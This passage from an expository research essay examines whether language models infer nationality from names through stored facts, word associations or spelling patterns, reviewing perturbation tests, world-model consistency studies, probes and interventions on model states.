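One option is to keep the first name and swap the surname, such as changing Juan Hernández to Juan Tanaka. Suppose the SVM gives "Juan" 3 points for Mexico, 2 for Peru and −2 for Japan, and gives "Tanaka" −2, −1 and 4. The totals are 1, 1 and 2, so the SVM predicts "Japanese". A model that has learned about Japanese migration to Peru might predict "Peruvian", and switch to "Brazilian" if we replace Juan with João, the Portuguese form. The SVM could also learn to do this if its training list included enough Peruvians and Brazilians with Japanese surnames, so we need to test it on the same names.

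We can also respell a name without changing its sound. GPT-4.1-mini correctly labelled Dumitru Șchiopu as Romanian. "Shkiopu" sounds about the same but has few of the same letter sequences, and it starts like some Albanian names. As a control, we should also change an equal number of letters in a way that does alter the sound. Here is an invented result:

| Answers that stay the same | Same sound | Different sound |
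|---|---|---|
| Language model | 85% | 55% |
| SVM | 50% | 48% |

Both kinds of change affect the SVM about equally. The share of answers the language model keeps is 30 points higher when the sound stays the same, so the model must be responding to something other than the number of changed letters.

The third option is to add a fact, such as "Santokh Singh Matharu, born in Nairobi". If the model changes its answer from "Indian" to "Kenyan", it has used knowledge of where Nairobi is. This doesn't show that it used world knowledge when given only the name. But we can test how easily the first answer changes by starting with weak hints and strengthening them until the model gives a different one.

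The five explanations also predict different effects for a new surname and an added birthplace:

| Explanation | Swap the surname | Add a birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Person recall | The original person no longer helps | Little effect if the model remembers the person well |
| Naming customs | Answer fits the combination of names | Model weighs the place against the name |
| Character patterns | Answer follows the new letters | No reliable move to the right country |
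| Common answers | Largest country that fits the new name | A clear birthplace overcomes the preference |
| Indistinguishable names or labels | Error disappears if only one country uses the new surname | Settles the choice between countries, but not between English and British |

### Experiments that changed names

In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) respelled surnames to see whether GPT-4o-mini would still associate them with high status. They took 300 surnames from Thailand and the United States and made a similar-sounding variant of each, for example by replacing "ph" with "f". The model rated people with these surnames from 0 to 10 on ten measures, including intelligence and suitability for an executive job.

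The model rated Thai surnames linked to royalty 0.66 points higher for intelligence than common Thai surnames. With respelled versions, the difference was 0.51 points, so about three quarters of the effect remained. The model may have recognised the original names, or it may have responded to their letter patterns, since most of the letters were unchanged. For example, changing one letter in the middle of an eight-letter name leaves 16 of its 26 runs of one to four letters the same. The study had no control that changed the sound of the names, so we can't separate the two explanations.

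The respelled names lost their advantage on some scales. In the United States, variants of elite surnames more often lowered the ratings for executive jobs, entry-level jobs and school admission. A respelling test could therefore give different results depending on the question.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also added facts about the candidates' grades and skills. When every candidate had strong qualifications, surnames linked to old families no longer had a clear effect on rated intelligence. When every candidate had weak qualifications, the effect in Thailand was only 0.09 points and could have been due to chance. The model relied on the surname mainly when it had no better information. A name classifier might likewise stop labeling Matharu "Indian" once its input included his birthplace.

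A test can also add a fact that contradicts what the name suggests. Aggarwal and colleagues gave models short texts that paired common names with countries where those names are not typical. When asked about the pairing, the models still tended to link names with their usual regions, even though the answer was in the text. In another test, the texts placed well-known people in the wrong country. Models that were better at recalling facts often did worse at following the text. If GPT-4.1-mini answers by recalling facts about the person, a false birthplace should change its answers less often for famous people than for obscure people with similar names.

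Any edit can change a model's output, so we also need to make edits that should not matter. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes 55,440 tests in which researchers swapped names in short professional profiles to look for bias in search programs. In a smaller set of tests, they compared swaps such as Emily for Lakisha with three other edits: replacing Emily with an invented word such as "Zephyrox", "dedicated" with "committed", and Harvard with Stanford. These controls are imperfect, because an invented word also removes a recognisable name, and universities have social associations too.

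The result should not depend on one unusual name either. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaces nationalities in test questions with typical names, so that "the Indian family" becomes "Santhosh's family". The researchers drew names from lists of ten and made three versions of each question, for a total of 9,240 prompts. They matched each name's gender to the original question so that they changed only one clue.

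The clues can also vary in strength. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) uses six versions of each conversation, ranging from no clue about the user's country to the statement "I am from [country]". Some of the others contain hints, such as the user buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac. The researchers check whether the model answers in suitable units, such as 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American. The version without clues shows which country's units the model uses by default. To do the same with names, we could start with no name, then add a first name, a surname, and a birthplace, one at a time.

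### Correct turns without a consistent map

A model can be right almost every time without a consistent picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

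They then trained models on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each set of directions had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the models learned to predict the next turn. Almost 100% of the predicted turns were legal. A model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A taxi can make the same moves after either route, so a model with a consistent map should treat the two alike. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model got 0.10 and a model trained on random routes got 0.50.

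The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. When they replaced 1% of turns, 66% were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were. The random-route model did much better, with 51% of its routes still valid when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

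Language models were inconsistent in a similar way on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information. But when two sets of statements left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave conflicting answers about what could be added. It scored 0.21 on this test, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

Names allow similar tests. In Iceland, a brother and sister might be called Jón Einarsson and Anna Einarsdóttir, because most surnames come from a parent's first name. A model that has learned this custom should usually give both the same nationality. The SVM has to learn the endings "-sson" and "-dóttir" separately. We could collect several hundred such pairs from different countries and compare how often each model gives siblings the same answer. We should count only pairs where at least one answer is right, because a model that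 labelled everyone American would give the same answer for every pair.

But failing a consistency test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-route taxi model's internal activity and found a highly accurate map of Manhattan. The model made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of where the taxi was, especially late in long rides when the destination was still far away. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the taxi's true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

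The same methods found much weaker maps in the two models trained on shortest routes. The researchers could reliably read the taxi's position for only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, compared with 99.6% in the random-route model. All three models almost always made legal turns and did poorly at treating equivalent routes alike, but only the random-route model had an accurate map. A language model that gave Jón and Anna different nationalities might similarly have learned the Icelandic custom and failed to apply it, or never have learned it.

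## Look for the knowledge inside the model

Researchers discovered only by looking inside the taxi models that almost always made legal turns that these models had very different internal maps. We can also look inside a language model for signs of stored knowledge. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders look inside GPT-4.1-mini, so the evidence comes from smaller models that anyone can download.

### States, probes and interventions

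A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models), and each layer updates those numbers. The list after a given layer is the model's state at that layer. The model computes its answer from the final state of the last token.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a state. To look for geography, we could give a model thousands of city names, record the states, and fit a formula that turns each state into a latitude and longitude. If the formula also works for cities we didn't use to fit it, the states contain information about location.

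But the model might never use that information. An intervention tests this by changing part of the model's internal state partway through its computation and letting it finish. If the answer changes as expected, and random changes of the same size rarely have that effect, the model probably uses that part of the state.

### One centre for each answer

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) recorded the states of four open models as they answered 2,256 factual questions. The 62 possible answers were 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. One question was which country Aníbal Ponce is a citizen of, and others were about where a town is or where a film comes from.

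For each answer, Rana averaged the states of all the questions to which a model gave that answer, whether or not it was right:

c_a = (1/|Q_a|) × Σ h_q

Here Q_a is the set of questions the model answered with a, and h_q is the state for question q at the chosen layer. The average c_a is the centre of answer a. Rana calculated the centres from questions about half of the subjects, then checked how often the state for a question about the other half was closest to the centre of the answer the model went on to give.

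In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later peaked at 94%. The other three models showed a similar single-layer jump between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. Centres built from one type of question also worked on other types. When Rana built Llama's country centres from questions about people's citizenship alone, they still identified its answers about towns and films. Across all such tests, the share late in the network was 91%, compared with 94% for the standard centres.

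Rana ran two controls to measure how often the match could be right without help from the model's states. When Rana shuffled the answers among questions of the same kind, the match was right 6–8% of the time. When Rana replaced each state with counts of the two- to four-character sequences in the question, which capture only its spelling, the match was right 11–18% of the time. Inoshita's SVM uses similar counts.

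The spelling control is a weak comparison for people's names, because many of the questions were about towns, films and companies. Inoshita's SVM had far more names to learn from and gets 48% of nationalities right. Even before the jump, the share was 20–55%, well above both controls. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from what the model has learned about the name before it retrieves the fact. We will need to separate such associations from both spelling and stored facts.

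### Moving a state to the right answer

Rana then tested whether the models use these centres. For each wrong answer, Rana changed the state at one layer to

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

This moves the state away from the centre of the model's answer and towards the centre of the right one. Late in the network, the move corrected 83–97% of wrong answers, depending on the model. Random moves of the same length often changed the reply but produced the right answer in only 2–4% of cases.

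Late moves are large, at 42–49% of the state's length, so they might simply write the new answer into the state. The timing is better evidence that the models use the centres. Moves of 5–8% of the state's length corrected at most 1% of wrong answers before the jump, while moves of about the same size corrected 4–16% just after it.

A successful move doesn't show that the model had stored the right answer, because Rana supplied that answer by choosing the centre. Moving a state towards a randomly chosen third answer worked almost as well, producing that answer in 82–95% of cases.

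### Recoverable errors

Rana also asked each question as multiple choice, with four options in four different orders. If a model got the open-ended version wrong but picked the right option in at least three of the four orders, Rana called the error a "near miss". The wrong answer doesn't have to be close to the right one, so "recoverable error" is a clearer name.

| Model | Correct answers to open questions | Wrong answers corrected by a late move | Recoverable errors, as a share of wrong answers |
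|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 97% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 97% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 83% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random each time would pass the multiple-choice test about 5% of the time. One that picked an option at random and kept to it however the options were ordered would pass 25% of the time. The three larger models did much better than either. The smallest model may lack the facts, or it may be bad at multiple choice. For example, a model that always picked the first option would never pass, even if it had stored the facts.

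The states also differed between recoverable errors and other wrong answers. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centre was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state when the error was recoverable, and between fourth and eighth nearest when it was not. If we pick one error of each kind at random, the right answer's centre ranks higher for the recoverable one about 75–82% of the time. The same comparison using the model's confidence in its reply gives only 49–66%, where 50% is chance.

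An error can be recoverable without being a near miss, or the reverse. If GPT-4.1-mini chose "Kenyan" for Santokh Singh Matharu when given a list of options, its far miss would be recoverable. If it chose "Ukrainian" again for Nataliya Moroz from a list that included "Belarusian", its near miss would not be recoverable.

A model can make a near miss with only enough information to identify the region, but it needs something that favours Belarus in particular to choose "Belarusian" repeatedly over "Ukrainian", "Russian" and "Polish". A recoverable error is therefore better evidence than a near miss that the model has stored the fact, but only if the wrong options are plausible. If they were "Japanese", "Kenyan" and "Peruvian", the model could choose "Belarusian" from the spelling of "Moroz" alone.

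We can run this test on GPT-4.1-mini without access to its internal states. The four nationalities offered should come from the same region and include the model's original wrong answer, since otherwise it might pick the right one only because that answer is missing. We should also make the SVM choose among the same four. The SVM will correct some of its own errors too, so only a higher correction rate for the language model would suggest that the language model has information beyond the spelling.

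### How partial evidence adds up

The right answer can come a close second because a model often combines several pieces of evidence, none of which is enough alone. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how models combine evidence in *Summing Up The Facts*, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each part of the model raised or lowered the score of each possible next word, which is possible because each final score is close to the sum of the parts' contributions.

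Some parts responded to the subject and raised words related to the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others responded to the word "country" and raised many countries, whatever the subject was. With invented scores, the sum might look like this:

| Source of evidence | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "country" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The subject alone would give "Rome", and the question alone would not separate Italy from Spain, so the model gets "Italy" only by adding the two together. The parts that respond to the subject do so even when the result is irrelevant to the question. For example, one still raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this explains why related but wrong words also get high scores.

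The choice model for confusions multiplies preference by similarity. Adding scores in a language model has the same effect, because the model exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities. A near miss can therefore occur even when the model has stored the right fact. Suppose its memory of Nataliya Moroz adds 2 points to "Belarusian", the form of her name adds 3 to both "Belarusian" and "Ukrainian", and a general preference adds 3 to "Ukrainian". "Belarusian" then totals 5 and "Ukrainian" 6, so the model answers "Ukrainian".

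Later research supports this additive account. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts that depend on a date given in the question. In four open models, the date affected the answer by two routes, one through the model's representation of the subject and one directly to the position where the model produces its answer. The effects of the two routes added up, and both contributed on most questions. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that two models could retrieve the same fact through several sets of layers. So if a model still answers correctly after one route is disabled, that doesn't prove the route was unused.

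### Telling memory from guesswork inside the model

Saynova and colleagues looked for differences inside a model between answers based on memorized facts and answers suggested by a name. They used causal tracing. They first added noise to the name's tokens, which lowered the probability of the original answer. They then restored the undamaged state at one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much of the probability came back.

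For remembered facts, the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. This fits the standard account, as summarised in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), that information about a subject builds up at its last token before later positions retrieve it. For confident answers about invented subjects, no single position was decisive. Other tests suggested that the late layers at the end of the prompt produced these answers.

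Saynova and colleagues trained a small network on only these measurements to sort answers into four types: remembered facts, answers suggested by the name or wording, uncertain guesses, and ordinary text that stated no fact. The network was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For Llama 2 7B, it recognised 218 of 250 remembered facts and mistook only 17 for answers suggested by the name or wording.

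We could apply the same method to an open model's answers on Wikipedia names to estimate how many people it remembers. However, the remembered facts were about well-known subjects and the suggested answers were about invented ones, so the network may partly have learned to detect familiar names. We would also need to examine the names individually, because when Saynova and colleagues mixed equal numbers of remembered facts, suggested answers and guesses, the average looked much like the average for remembered facts alone.

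### Reading coordinates from a model

Inoshita's idea of world knowledge includes more than stored facts about people. A model might also have learned where countries are relative to each other, and near misses could come from something like an internal map.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for such a map in Llama 2. They recorded its states for 39,585 place names and fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in the state. They scored the probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. For places not used in the fitting, R² was 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. The continents were recognisable when they plotted the predictions.

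Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out a problem with this evidence. If the state records only which country a place is in, the probe could learn one location for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. The plot would still look like a map, but the locations would come from the probe's training rather than from the model's state.

To check whether the model itself contains the geography, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, this error rose from 7.1% to 16.4% when the place's country was left out. The probe put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark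 called this weak evidence that the model does contain the geography.

### The same probe on word associations

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the test with static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings give each word a fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. He represented each place by averaging the embeddings of the words in its name. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50–0.59, compared with 0.88–0.91 for Llama 2.

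He also tested entity vectors, which Poerner and colleagues had used with BERT. These are fixed too, but London in England and London in Ontario can have different vectors. The table compares latitude and longitude results for three representations on the same 5,984 places.

| Input to the probe | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
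| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The correlation within countries measures how well the probe orders places in the same country from south to north or west to east. The probe does this better with Llama 2 than with the fixed vectors, but still poorly. Llama 2's advantage comes mostly from identifying the right country, which is enough for a very high score. A predictor that is given the true country and always outputs its average location gets an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama 2's.

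Some of the associations behind these scores have little to do with maps. Embeddings of places further east were more similar to those of British spellings such as "organising", while embeddings of places further west were more similar to those of American university names. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every probe did worse than always guessing the average location of the missing places.

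Llama 2 may still have finer geographical information than the first probe used. Barenholtz removed everything in the model's states that he could predict from the country and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the word embeddings could predict, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. He concludes only that reading coordinates from language models' states is not enough to show that they have maps, not that they lack them.

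### How word associations can produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed mathematically why word associations can produce map-like patterns. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear near each other. The strength of their association is approximately

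M_ij = log[P_ij / (P_i × P_j)]

M_ij is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance. The main assumption is that, for place names, M_ij depends only on the distance between the places. It is high for neighbours and falls as the distance grows.

Word embedding methods find the strongest patterns in the table of these associations. In mathematical terms, the patterns are the table's eigenvectors. If Φ_iμ is the value of word i in pattern μ and λ_μ is the pattern's strength, the word's position along that pattern is

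W_iμ = Φ_iμ × √λ_μ

Three countries are enough to see how this works. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lie in a row from north to south. Suppose their association halves with each step:

| | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Latvia | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lithuania | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

After we subtract what the three countries have in common, the strongest pattern is proportional to (1, 0, −1) and has a strength of 0.75. It places Estonia at 0.61, Latvia at 0 and Lithuania at −0.61. The countries are in the right order and evenly spaced, although the table contains no coordinates.

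With many evenly spaced places around a loop, moving everything along by one step leaves the table unchanged. The patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. If the association falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest. If it falls exponentially, for example, with σ controlling how gradually, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to

√[2σ / (1 + σ²k²)]

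This gets smaller as k increases. Places along a line rather than a loop give similar waves. The slowest wave rises steadily from one end of the line to the other, so a linear probe can read the approximate position from it and use faster waves to refine the estimate. For a two-dimensional map, Karkada and colleagues derive a limit for the probe's squared error that falls roughly in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of patterns the probe uses.

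The researchers tested the theory on the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the patterns that would arise if associations depended only on the distance between states, then compared them with the patterns in real word embeddings and in a large language model. The strongest patterns were similar, and their values changed gradually across the country.

Two words don't even have to appear together to end up close together in a model. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between pairs of months, but the months still formed a circle in the embeddings. Other words supplied the missing information, because "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". In the same way, Estonia and Latvia might end up close together because both appear near "Baltic".

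The proofs cover only word embeddings. Large language models also adjust their states to the context, for example to tell whether "May" is a month, and the theory doesn't explain how they do this.

### Patterns in the name and patterns in the text

Word associations can therefore cause near misses too. In the three-country example, the full vectors for neighbouring countries are 1.0 apart, while those for Estonia and Lithuania are 1.22 apart. A model with these vectors and a slightly blurred state would mistake Estonians for Latvians more often than for Lithuanians. This pattern of errors would require no information about the Baltic countries beyond which words tend to appear together.

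The contrast between surface patterns and world knowledge leaves no clear place for these associations. They are not in the name, so they count as world knowledge under the definition we have used. But many researchers would call them surface patterns of the training text. It is clearer to separate three sources of information:

| Source | What it might contribute for Nataliya Moroz | What it can't do alone |
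|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the name | Names with these letters are often Ukrainian | Keep the same answer when a respelling removes the letters |
| Patterns in the training text | "Moroz" often appears near "Kyiv" and "Minsk" | Reliably follow a fact that contradicts the usual associations |
| Stored facts and customs | This person competed for Belarus | Help with people or customs the model never learned about |

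Inoshita's SVM can use only the first source. When a language model does better than the SVM, it may be using the second source, the third or both. If the language model made more near misses than the SVM, even at equal accuracy, we still couldn't tell which of these it was using.

A control like Barenholtz's could help answer this question. We could represent each of Inoshita's 60,277 training names by the average of its static word embeddings, train a simple classifier on these averages, and run it on the test names. If it made as many near misses as the language model on the names both got wrong, word associations would be enough to explain the near misses. Entity vectors would be a useful second control because they carry the associations of the individual person. If a classifier trained on them did much better than the one trained on word embeddings, information about individuals would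 matter more than the associations of their names.

Barenholtz also recommends tests in which the facts contradict the usual associations, such as Paris, Texas, for places and Matharu for people. A model that gets many of these right is using more than knowledge of which words usually appear together.

### Does the model use its map?

None of these controls can show whether a language model uses the geographical information in its states. Chen, Gan and colleagues (*More than Correlation*, 2023) tested this on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They changed its state for Tokyo until a probe placed the city at Buenos Aires. A classifier trained to read countries from the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea, but these shifts were too small to change its answer.

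Chen and colleagues also changed GPT-Neo's internal states while it was completing sentences about which country a city is in. Edits that brought the decoded coordinates closer to the true ones raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits in the opposite direction reduced it almost to zero. They suggest that the model was already using its spatial information about as well as it could. But a large enough edit can damage a state whether or not it contains a map, so we would need to compare this drop in accuracy with the drop from random edits of the same size.

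These results also don't show whether the model has a map or only a list of which country each city is in. If the probe mostly reads a city's country, moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires mostly replaces "Japan" with "Argentina". A better test would move a town within one country, such as from northern to southern Italy, and ask the model whether the town is closer to Milan or Palermo. If the answer changed while the model still placed the town in Italy, the model would be using something more specific than the town's country.

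Interventions on other kinds of position have had clearer effects. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a single neuron in Llama 2 that tracked when works of art and entertainment came out, which changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing a model's internal positions for objects in a scene changed its answers about where the objects were. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that edits in the middle layers reliably changed answers to spatial questions, but describes the underlying information as fragmented and dependent on how the researchers set the task. A model can therefore use positions in one task without having a single map for all tasks.

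### Effects beyond co-occurrence

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested whether models learn more than which words appear together. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children, along with descriptions of the surrounding scene. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the scene and one for speech, so the models had to learn that a book in the scene was related to the spoken word "book".

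The models learned to use the scene to predict speech. The spoken word "book" was easier to predict when the scene contained a book than when it contained a toy. Early in training, this effect was strongest for words whose scene and speech tokens had often appeared in the same passage. Later, the effect kept growing but was less closely related to how often the tokens had appeared together. Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone can't explain what the models learned.

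They also identified which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried the scene word to the point where the model predicted the spoken one. When they switched these heads off late in training, the average surprisal of the correct word, or how unexpected it was, rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. The models were therefore using the scene through these specific heads.

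Wu and colleagues counted only how often the two tokens appeared in the same passage. The experiment with months shows that indirect associations can be enough without direct ones. Their result therefore counts against the simplest explanation, that a model just learns how often pairs of words appear together, but not against every explanation based on word statistics. The models were also small, and the task had nothing to do with geography.

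For nationality, we could use an open model whose training text is public. We would count how often each surname appears near each nationality, and build word embeddings from the same text to capture indirect associations. The most informative names would be those that both measures link to the wrong country. If the model still labelled many of these people correctly, including people who don't appear in the text, neither word associations nor memory of individuals would easily explain it.
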